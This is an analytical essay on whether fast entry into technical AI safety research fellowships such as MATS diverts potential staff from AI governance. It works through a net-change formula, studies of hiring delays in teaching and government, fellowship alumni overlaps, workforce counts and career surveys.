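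The forecast is uncertain because MATS hasn't formally checked its earlier work on hiring needs. In the first half of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts for MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. When a reader asked how well that study had held up, Teichman replied that its categories still seemed sound but the emphasis was shifting. AI companies still wanted Iterators, he wrote, while admitting that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years.

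Evidence from 2026 is consistent with high barriers for beginners, but doesn't show that AI caused them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* covers a single day, so it can't show whether junior openings have declined. BlueDot's employers wanted people who could work independently, but the supervision shortage would explain this even if AI had no effect. Anthropic has continued to hire many of its own fellows, so new researchers can still get jobs at a leading company once its staff have seen their work.

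Someone applying now who starts MATS in January 2027 and takes a twelve-month extension will finish in April 2028, a few months into the period when employers expected demand for junior hires to fall. By then, MATS may be training more than 300 fellows a year. If employers are right, the time to a first stipend might not change, but the wait between training and a salaried job would get longer.

Governance could be less affected, because employers expected strategic judgement and working with people to become more valuable. They also saw growing demand for people who can turn technical work into policy. That would reduce research's advantage in speed, but governance would be no easier to enter because many newcomers would still lack the government experience employers want.

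## How faster research entry could draw people from governance

Dana, the hypothetical statistics graduate, could do either technical research or policy work. Suppose she slightly prefers policy, but a research fellowship offers her a stipend from January and she thinks a government job is years away. She takes the fellowship, then a research job, and never moves into policy.

The argument that quick entry into research leaves fewer people working in governance depends on there being many people like Dana. They must be suited to both kinds of work, speed, pay or status must influence their choice, and most of them must be unable to switch later. Governance employers must also have had jobs for them.

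### The premises

However much research programmes grow, they will draw few people from governance unless enough people suit both fields. Some people do consider both. MATS lets applicants select both its policy and empirical tracks, and a former software engineer went from a summer policy fellowship to a job at GovAI.

Faster entry also has to affect people's choice of career to draw them from governance. Someone who thinks technical research matters far more than policy will choose it even if it takes longer to enter, so faster entry wouldn't change their decision. Speed probably matters most to people who expect AI to advance fast. If someone sees a 10% chance each year that it will become too late for their work to help, they should expect a 19% chance that a job starting in two years will start too late.

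People choose between technical research and governance based on how long they expect to wait, and their expectations may be wrong. The average federal hire takes a little over three months, but a student who believes it takes three years may never apply. In that case, better information could mean fewer people are drawn away from governance, even if hiring got no faster.

The effect of faster entry on people's career choices is hard to separate from the effect of pay. In the UK's technology department, new AI safety researchers can expect nearly twice the salary of a policy adviser. In a survey in *The Future of Civilians in National Security*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, respondents split evenly when asked to choose between a mission-focused government job and a better-paid private one. If pay is the main attraction of research, faster government hiring won't bring many people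 back to governance.

The effect of status is harder to judge. A place on a selective research fellowship is impressive, but GovAI accepts an even smaller share of its applicants. Research may have more prestige at a university with a strong computer science department and less among people who hope to work in Congress.

If most diverted people moved to governance after a few years, governance would get them late instead of losing them. But such moves may be rare, because a researcher with five years' experience might have to accept lower pay and a more junior post in government, and would still need to learn how agencies work.

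The premise about jobs matters just as much. If Dana would have spent two years applying for policy jobs without getting one, choosing research instead reduces the number of applicants but not the number of people working in governance.

### Counting gains and losses

Research programmes can also add people to governance. Someone from outside the field might join a fellowship, learn about the risks of AI and decide to work on policy. The net effect is:

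**Net change in governance workers = −D(1 − m) + qE**

D is the number of people diverted, and m is the share of them who later move to governance. E is the number of extra people research programmes bring into the field, and q is the share of them who choose governance.

In a hypothetical case, research programmes divert 20 people from governance, and 15% of them (three people) later move to governance, leaving a loss of 17. The programmes also bring in 30 people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and 20% of them (six people) choose governance, which reduces the net loss to 11. If the programmes brought in 85 such people instead of 30, 17 would choose governance and there would be no net loss.

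| Case | Diverted people who never return | Extra people who choose governance | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17 | 6 | −11 |
| 85 extra people instead of 30 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Half of diverted people later move to governance | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Half of extra people choose governance | 17 | 15 | −2 |
| 5 people diverted instead of 20 | 4.25 | 6 | +1.75 |

With the original values of m and q, governance breaks even when research programmes bring in 4.25 extra people for each person they divert. The number of extra people, E, is smaller than the number of fellows because it excludes those who would have entered the field anyway. No alignment programme has published a comparison of its fellows with rejected applicants, so the size of E is unknown.

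Even the sign of the net effect is uncertain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that at least 2,000 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If 1% of them were diverted from governance, D would be 20. If about 4% were people who would never otherwise have entered the field, E would be 85 and the loss would disappear. Only a very accurate survey could tell these cases apart.

The formula also counts people only after any later career moves. If the three returning researchers take five years to switch, governance is 14 people short during those years and 11 short afterwards. The larger number matters more to someone who thinks the next five years will decide how governments regulate AI.

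### Whether the same people suit both fields

Critics can reply that research and governance draw on different people. If so, D would be close to zero, and governance would gain six people in the example. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates know little about government, and many people with policy backgrounds would presumably struggle with a fellowship's machine-learning test.

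But even if only a small share of research fellows would also suit governance, losing them can matter to governance because it trains far fewer people. Twenty people are 1% of 2,000 research fellows, but they would be 4% of 500 policy fellows. They may also be especially valuable to governance, since employers expect to need more people who can turn technical work into policy. A critic who dismisses the loss needs to show that almost nobody suits both fields.

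### Research as preparation for policy

A more optimistic view is that doing technical work first makes people better policy staff. Horizon's rules give this some support, because a few years of research could qualify Dana for a placement at a federal agency rather than only at a think tank, if Horizon considers the work relevant.

The benefit depends on how many researchers move into governance. In the original example, only three of the 20 diverted people do. The six extra people who choose governance reduce the loss from 20 to 14, so each of the three would have to contribute 4.7 times as much as an ordinary governance worker to make up for it. If half of the 20 moved, each would need to contribute only 1.4 times as much as an ordinary governance worker.

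A factor of 1.4 seems plausible for a job that involves judging whether a company's safety tests are any good, but less so for negotiating a bill. Someone who had spent the same years in Congress would know more of the people and procedures involved. Some technical study probably helps most people in AI policy, but they may not need years of it.

Researchers can also influence policy without changing jobs, for example by developing a test that a regulator later adopts. The formula overstates the harm because it counts these researchers as a complete loss to governance.

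### Too few governance jobs

Another objection is that job openings, rather than applicants, limit the size of the governance field. GovAI, for example, trains far more fellows than it can hire. If 20 people chose research but only a quarter would have found governance jobs, the true value of D is five.

The job shortage also affects the people whom research programmes bring in. If only a quarter of the six who choose governance find jobs, the gain falls from 6 to 1.5 and the net loss falls from 11 to 2.75. If the number of governance jobs is fixed and employers can fill them all, diversion does not change the number of governance workers.

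Faster entry into research could still affect who gets governance jobs. An agency that loses its first choice to research will hire its second choice, and the harm depends on the difference between them. That difference may be small when there are many good applicants. James, Kraft and Papay found in *Local Supply, Temporal Dynamics, and Unrealized Potential in Teacher Hiring* that the number of applicants for a job in Boston's public schools had little to do with the quality of the person hired. They suggest that schools may struggle to identify the best candidates. If AI policy employers have the same difficulty, a few more good applicants might not improve their hires much.

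I don't think a shortage of jobs removes the concern entirely. At least a few governance training programmes have left places empty, and Horizon can pay a fellow's salary when an agency has no money for a new post. Another suitable applicant there could mean another person working in governance. The shortage is a much stronger objection for ordinary federal vacancies, which attract more applicants than there are jobs.

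### Applicants who give up waiting

The most detailed evidence that slow hiring drives people away comes from teaching. *Missed Opportunities* (Levin and Quinn, 2003) examined four urban US school districts that made many of their job offers in mid to late summer. Each had at least five times as many applicants as jobs, yet all four started the school year with unfilled posts.

Between 31% and 58% of applicants withdrew, depending on the district. Of those who withdrew, 50–70% cited the late timeline as a reason, while 2–24% cited salary. In the slowest district, which hired nobody until mid-August, 58% of applicants who had passed the initial screening withdrew. Nearly half of those surveyed said they would have accepted the district's offer if it had arrived at the same time as the one they took. If their answers were accurate and typical, slow hiring drove away about a quarter of the screened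 applicants.

Only 56 people in that district answered the question, and they were explaining a decision they had already made. The study's publisher, The New Teacher Project, also helps districts recruit teachers, so it had an interest in showing that better hiring practices matter.

Slow hiring can also lower the quality of new staff. Applicants who withdrew from the slowest district had higher average grades than the teachers it hired (3.21 compared with 2.96). Papay and Kraft (2016) found in *The productivity costs of inefficient hiring practices* that hiring teachers after the school year began lowered pupils' achievement by 0.042 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.026 in reading. Some of this effect came from temporary disruption, but late-hired mathematics teachers remained less effective, which suggests that schools had missed better candidates. James and colleagues found that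 jobs posted earlier were more likely to be filled and attracted better hires.

Private employers also lose candidates by waiting. *The effect of job offer timing on offer acceptance, performance, and turnover* (2010), an analysis of 3,012 candidates at one large company, found that both students and experienced workers were more likely to accept earlier offers. People who accepted later offers performed just as well and were no more likely to leave. The company may have made its fastest offers to people who already seemed keen, which would exaggerate the effect of speed.

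For *The Importance of Recruitment in Job Choice* (1990), Rynes, Bretz and Gerhart interviewed 41 graduating students twice during their job searches. Twenty turned down a visit to an employer because the invitation came too late. Delays put off students with higher grades more than other students, and the students who lost interest in an employer because of a delay had more job offers than the rest. Many students took a long silence to mean that the employer had rejected them or preferred someone else. Two earlier studies had found no harm from delays, but Rynes and colleagues point out that one relied on recruiters' perceptions and the other lost many of its participants before it ended.

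### Counts from government recruitment

US officials have worried for years about losing applicants to slow hiring, but they seldom have numbers. In *Testimony of John Crum* (2008), Crum, from the Merit Systems Protection Board, told the Senate that federal applicants often waited five or six months for an offer, whereas new hires considered two months or less reasonable. He said it was impossible to know exactly how many applicants had dropped out because of barriers in the process. TIGTA (2024), the inspector general for the US tax agency, warned that slow hiring could lose applicants to other employers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) lists better offers and the cost of living as other reasons candidates turn down federal jobs.

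GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) reports that about 7% of applicants with little experience who qualified for a tentative offer between fiscal 2017 and 2022 didn't accept it. About 14% of those who later received a final offer didn't accept it. Officials and others in the industry said the length of the process could be a cause, since people found other jobs or could no longer move at short notice. Some applicants needed an extra psychological evaluation, which in recent years has taken more than two years on average.

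These figures leave out people who gave up between the two offers. But much of the loss happened earlier, when 62% of the people invited to take the aptitude test never took it. The medical delays later in the process could only have put off those who already knew about them.

*Thick Red Tape and the Thin Blue Line* (Linos and Riesch, 2020) examines a related problem, why candidates for the Los Angeles police abandoned their applications. The largest share, 35%, dropped out at a long personal history form. The researchers randomly assigned candidates to receive either a standard email or a redesigned email and a text message. The redesigned email and text increased the number of completed forms by 15%, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked on the project. At least some of the people who stopped applying had evidently not settled on another career, because a reminder was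 enough to keep them going.

Keeping more applicants in a hiring process isn't always useful. The People Lab's *Does simplifying application processes improve recruitment efforts in the public sector?* reports that faster testing in Los Angeles was associated with more candidates continuing, but that removing an early background form also kept unqualified people in the process.

A longer wait doesn't always mean fewer hires either. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024) compares recruitment before and after fiscal 2018. The average time to hire an officer rose from 360 to 578 days, but the share of applicants who started work rose from 1.9% to 2.5%. The agency had also made some steps easier and relaxed its rules on past marijuana use, which may have mattered more than the wait.

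### What carries over to AI careers

The most relevant finding is that people with other options are less willing to wait. Someone suited to both research and governance has more options than someone suited to only one. A candidate waiting 11 months for a job that requires a Top Secret clearance could easily get a fellowship offer in the meantime. They might not have to choose, though, because a 12-week fellowship could fit into the wait. Governance would lose them only if they then took a research job instead of the government one.

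The teaching studies are a poor guide to how many people would change fields, because about four in five of the teachers who withdrew took teaching jobs in other districts. The closest equivalent in AI policy is someone who gives up on a federal agency and joins a think tank. The government loses a worker, but that person still works in governance.

These studies also follow people who had already applied for a job. Students could be drawn away from governance much earlier, when they choose a degree or decide which fellowships to try, and hiring records don't include people who never applied. Quicker hiring would also do little for people put off by the years of experience a policy job requires.

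People choosing an AI career may be more or less patient than the teachers. In the student interviews, graduate students and people with work experience were less likely to turn down visits because of late invitations, and many applicants for policy jobs have done graduate study, have work experience, or both. Teachers needed a job before September, so a district that hired in August forced them to decide whether to wait, while a policy applicant who already has a job can wait for an agency without losing a salary. But someone who expects AI to change the world within a few years may be less willing to wait.

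## What career moves and field surveys show about diversion

Clay, who compiled the LinkedIn profiles of fellowship alumni, made the most direct case for diversion in August 2025. After about 30 hours of research and conversations with some two dozen people, Clay argued that training programmes steer newcomers into research even though leaders think other skills are more valuable.

### A training system built for researchers

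Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and found only three for people who didn't want to do research. Each of the three accepted at most 2% of its applicants. Yet 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the skills most worth recruiting.

Clay thinks newcomers who see mostly research fellowships conclude that research is the only way in. Clay guesses that someone who just misses a fellowship, at the 94th percentile for research skill, might be at the 99th percentile for government work and never try it. A research fellowship may also help people get other jobs, because employers take it as a sign of commitment. Clay imagines an experienced manager with an MBA competing for a senior management job against a MATS alumnus who has risen to manage researchers, and expects many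 employers to see the alumnus as more committed. If so, even someone who would rather work in policy has a reason to do research first.

Much of this has little to do with the choice between alignment research and governance, because Clay counts governance research as research. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* puts GovAI and IAPS in the same research-focused group as MATS. If 20 people had chosen GovAI over MATS, governance would have 20 more trainees and Clay would have the same complaint. The argument is relevant to diversion only for people who would otherwise have worked directly in government or advocacy, and some of them may have gone into governance research rather than alignment research.

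The leaders' rankings are also weak evidence about AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites what seems to be the same survey, from 2024, and describes it as unclear how far the results apply to AI safety. Leaders who want more policy expertise may also have experienced officials in mind, and skipping a research fellowship doesn't give a newcomer that experience.

One reader replied to Clay that a lot of effort already goes into training people for government and policy. The reader thought leadership had no such programme, mostly because nobody knows how to teach it well. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* gives some support to the claim about policy. In the most competitive tier, its grid of programmes lists seven technical fellowships and at least five policy ones, including Horizon and TechCongress. It calls the placements somewhat vibes-based, and an AI model helped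 fill in the grid. The grid also doesn't show programme sizes, and one MATS cohort has more than three times as many people as Horizon's largest.

Another reader, who has done a lot of hiring, would choose the MATS alumnus over the manager with the MBA. This reader had trained technical people to be adequate managers but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed. If they are right, people who start in research can become leaders later, and the field doesn't lose their other abilities for good. But both were talking about running technical teams. Employers told MATS that many technical candidates don't know how officials make policy, and managing researchers wouldn't teach them that.

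The same hiring manager partly supported Clay on credentials. Of four successful hires with unusual backgrounds, the manager thought two or three might have been passed over if the person reading their applications hadn't noticed what made them stand out. MATS alumni face this problem less because employers know what doing well at MATS looks like.

Clay's count of three is out of date. GovAI and IAPS now offer tracks for non-research work. ML4Good created its governance course in response to the same problem. MATS's *Stream overview* for winter 2026 includes projects on founding organisations and building the field.

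### Unfilled places in governance programmes

The empty places at some of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships could mean that potential fellows went into alignment research instead, but they could equally mean that too few people are qualified.

Suppose a governance programme has 30 places and 1,000 applicants, of whom 22 meet its standard. Perhaps eight more people would have met it but took research fellowships instead, or perhaps there are no such people. In both cases, the programme accepts 22 of its 1,000 applicants and leaves eight places empty.

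Many research fellowships also leave places empty, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. If quick entry were drawing large numbers of suitable people out of governance, research programmes should find it easier to fill their places. A simpler explanation for the empty places in both fields is that too few people meet the standards, or that the standards are too high. Some diversion could still be happening, since people can leave governance for a research programme that has empty places.

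Many people apply to governance programmes, and interest doesn't seem to be falling as research programmes grow. Applications to GovAI rose by 86% in 2025. Completed applications to MATS fell to 1,296 in the round after summer 2025, but by summer 2026 they were 52% higher than a year earlier. Neither increase shows how many applicants were strong. Horizon has also been growing, and it says its size is limited by its own staff capacity rather than a lack of suitable people.

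The IAPS fellowship is a useful case because it resembles MATS in length, pay and timing. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* has room for up to 45 people, and the final number depends partly on the quality of applicants. It does not require technical or policy experience.

| | MATS, winter 2027 | IAPS, spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | early to mid-November 2026 | early December 2026 |
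| Start | 19 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | $18,000 for three months, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London |
| Extension | 6 to 12 months; about three-quarters of fellows continue | 4 to 12 weeks; more than half of the last cohort continued |

A person who could get into both programmes would start about five weeks sooner at MATS, but that difference probably decides few careers. The extensions probably matter more, because a MATS fellow can expect up to a year of further income while looking for a job and an IAPS fellow can expect three months at most. Someone who chose MATS for its extension would be choosing it for financial security rather than speed, so faster government hiring might not change their mind.

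### Few people do both kinds of fellowship

If people often changed fields, many alumni of technical programmes should also have done governance fellowships. Clay's profile data show how many people had done each pair of programmes, in either order. The largest overlaps were GovAI with ERA and MATS with SPAR, at thirteen people each. Only four people had done both MATS and Talos.

MATS and GovAI have the most profiles in the data but aren't one of the ten most closely linked pairs. The last pairs on that list share four people each, so at most four of the people profiled can have done both.

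Larger programmes should share more alumni by chance. One way to adjust for this is to divide the number of shared alumni by the number of possible pairs of profiles, one from each programme. For GovAI and ERA, that means dividing 13 by 118 × 84.

| Programmes | People who did both | Per 10,000 possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI and ERA | 13 | 13.1 |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 | 9.6 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 | 3.3 |
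| MATS and Talos | 4 | 3.0 |
| MATS and GovAI | at most 4 | at most 1.6 |

By this measure, the link between GovAI and ERA is at least eight times as strong as the one between MATS and GovAI. However, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* lists tracks in governance, technical governance and technical safety, so the link isn't purely between governance programmes, and some of the 13 may have done technical work at ERA before or after GovAI.

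The weak links between technical and governance programmes are consistent with two opposite explanations. Research and governance may attract different people, in which case hardly anyone is diverted, or research may attract and keep people who would have suited governance. The table would look the same whether 20 people had chosen research over governance and never gone back or had never considered governance.

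The data also miss people who change fields by getting a job. A MATS alumnus hired directly by a regulator does not need a governance fellowship, and may be more likely to succeed in policy than someone who does. More people therefore probably move between the fields than the table shows.

### People who consider both

MATS applicants' track choices come closer to showing how many people are open to both fields. Of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, 445 chose policy and strategy and 373 chose technical governance, which covers technical work that supports regulation. Applicants could choose several tracks, so between 445 and 818 people, or 20% to 37% of applicants, chose at least one of these two.

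The empirical track, which involves experiments on AI models, attracted 1,683 people. The number who also chose a governance track would be the best available estimate of how many people might do either. The published totals show that at least 35 people chose both, because 638 applicants in the last stage had chosen the empirical track and 201 had chosen policy and strategy, which adds up to 35 more than the 804 applicants in that stage. The number could be as high as 818. MATS could work out the exact figure from its application forms in a few minutes.

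MATS also recruits people who already work in policy. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* invited applications from policy professionals who write well, know how government works and can engage with AI systems. MATS particularly wanted people from fields such as national security, cyber security and US–China relations. At least one of the policy projects in its winter 2026 round was in Washington. An official who leaves an agency for one of these projects leaves government but may still work on AI governance, so counting every MATS fellow as a technical researcher would overstate diversion.

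Some technical people move towards policy. Of the 28 policy fellows IAPS lists for 2026, at least ten have studied or worked in computing, engineering or data science. One made a clear move out of technical work. He wrote a master's thesis on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), worked as an engineer at Intel and completed MATS before joining IAPS, where he contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI. Another fellow also did research at MATS, but she came from more than 20 years in national security and foreign policy and studied subjects such as AI-enabled bioterrorism, so hers is not a clear move out of technical work.

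Another fellow built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at NASA before spending a decade in the British Foreign Office. Technical people were moving into government long before alignment fellowships existed, so a count that starts with those fellowships omits those earlier moves.

People also move from policy to technical work. A former IAPS fellow is doing a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, though its subject could still be close to policy. GovAI says alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind and the US Senate in 2025, but doesn't specify whether the DeepMind jobs were technical.

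These cases show that people can change fields, but not how often they do. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to follow everyone who finished a given MATS cohort and record each job they took over several years. Clay's profiles would be a reasonable place to start.

### How fast each field has grown

In September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, according to a rough count of staff at organisations in the field. Similar estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the technical workforce doubled in three years while the non-technical workforce grew fivefold. Even if the true non-technical number in 2022 was 200, that workforce still grew faster.

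Research fellowships now train four or five times as many people as governance fellowships, yet non-technical work added about 400 people over those three years and technical work about 300. This weakens the claim that research has left governance short of people. Governance employers must have found many of their staff outside the fellowships. Some may have come from government, since the IAPS fellows include a former senior US Army official and someone who leads work with national security bodies at the UK AI Security Institute. Comparing training places, as Clay does, may therefore miss much of how people enter governance.

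The count has serious weaknesses. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at one university centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted. Someone at another institute thought only about a quarter of its 25 non-technical staff worked on the risks of advanced AI. Both kinds of error are probably common.

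The 500 also include campaigners, forecasters and grantmakers. Only about 85 worked at the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute or the US centre, and the count leaves out ordinary civil servants and legislative staff. It is therefore a poor measure of government policy careers, the part of governance where slow entry should matter most.

Growth doesn't rule out diversion either. If research had diverted 20 people, non-technical work would have 500 workers instead of 520, a gap of 4% that this count is far too rough to detect. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a reliable headcount for 2026 among the figures that most need publishing. It also found almost no public information about who governance organisations want to hire.

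### What people report about their choices

Surveys could measure motives more directly, but the existing ones focused on other questions. One survey covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to. Twenty-one had or preferred a technical career, 13 had or preferred one in governance, and the rest were in the same position with movement building. Respondents rated how much various barriers had held them back, with higher scores for bigger barriers.

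| Barrier (score out of 5) | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Too few well-paid local jobs | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| Unsure how much training they need | 3.08 | 2.55 |
| Lack of money, for example to take unpaid time off | 2.92 | 1.90 |
| Lack of mentorship | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| Lack of feedback on their work | 1.23 | 2.50 |

People in governance worried more about jobs and money, while people in technical work worried more about mentorship and feedback. That fits the idea that funding makes research easier to enter. But one group had only 13 people, so two or three unusual answers could move its average by half a point. Jobs in both fields are also scarcer in Australia than in London or Washington.

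A bigger problem with using the survey to test for diversion is that it grouped people by the career they had or wanted. Someone who once preferred policy but gave up on it would be counted among the 21 technical people and would report the same concern about mentorship.

MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés and 24 with professional connections. None of the listed answers was about how quickly they found work, and everyone asked had already chosen MATS. The résumé answers fit Clay's view that a research fellowship is valuable as a credential.

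Older surveys asked about a different choice. CSET's *Career Preferences of AI Talent* draws on a 2019 survey of people who did AI doctorates in the United States. Most had begun their PhDs planning an academic career, and a smaller majority had wanted to work in the private sector. The AI job market has changed greatly since then, and people willing to spend years on a doctorate may care less about quick entry than applicants for a three-month fellowship.

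Beliefs about which work is useful also affect career choices. A forum essay that urged more people to try technical alignment research now carries a note from May 2023 withdrawing the advice. The writer had come to see policy work as more tractable and alignment research as less so, and thought most people starting their careers should try governance unless they had outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else. Speed of entry was not one of the reasons. Anyone who followed the original advice would look diverted in a table of career moves, even if they had never thought about how long government hiring takes.

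None of these surveys separates speed from pay, interest or skill. The closest model is Levin and Quinn's survey, which asked teachers whether an equally early offer would have kept them. A survey of alignment researchers could ask whether they would have chosen a policy job that started as soon as their fellowship did, and then whether equal pay as well would have changed their answer. Suppose that, of 100 researchers who had seriously considered governance, ten would have switched for an equally quick start and another 15 only if the pay were also equal. Quicker hiring alone would then have led ten of them to choose governance.

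If 20 of this year's 2,000 research fellows were diverted, a random sample of 400 would include about four of them, which would be compatible with a true total of anywhere from about 5 to 50. Surveying the MATS applicants who chose both empirical and governance tracks would be more efficient, since most of the others were probably never going to work in policy. Even this survey would miss people who wanted a government career but assumed it would take too long and never applied for anything in governance.
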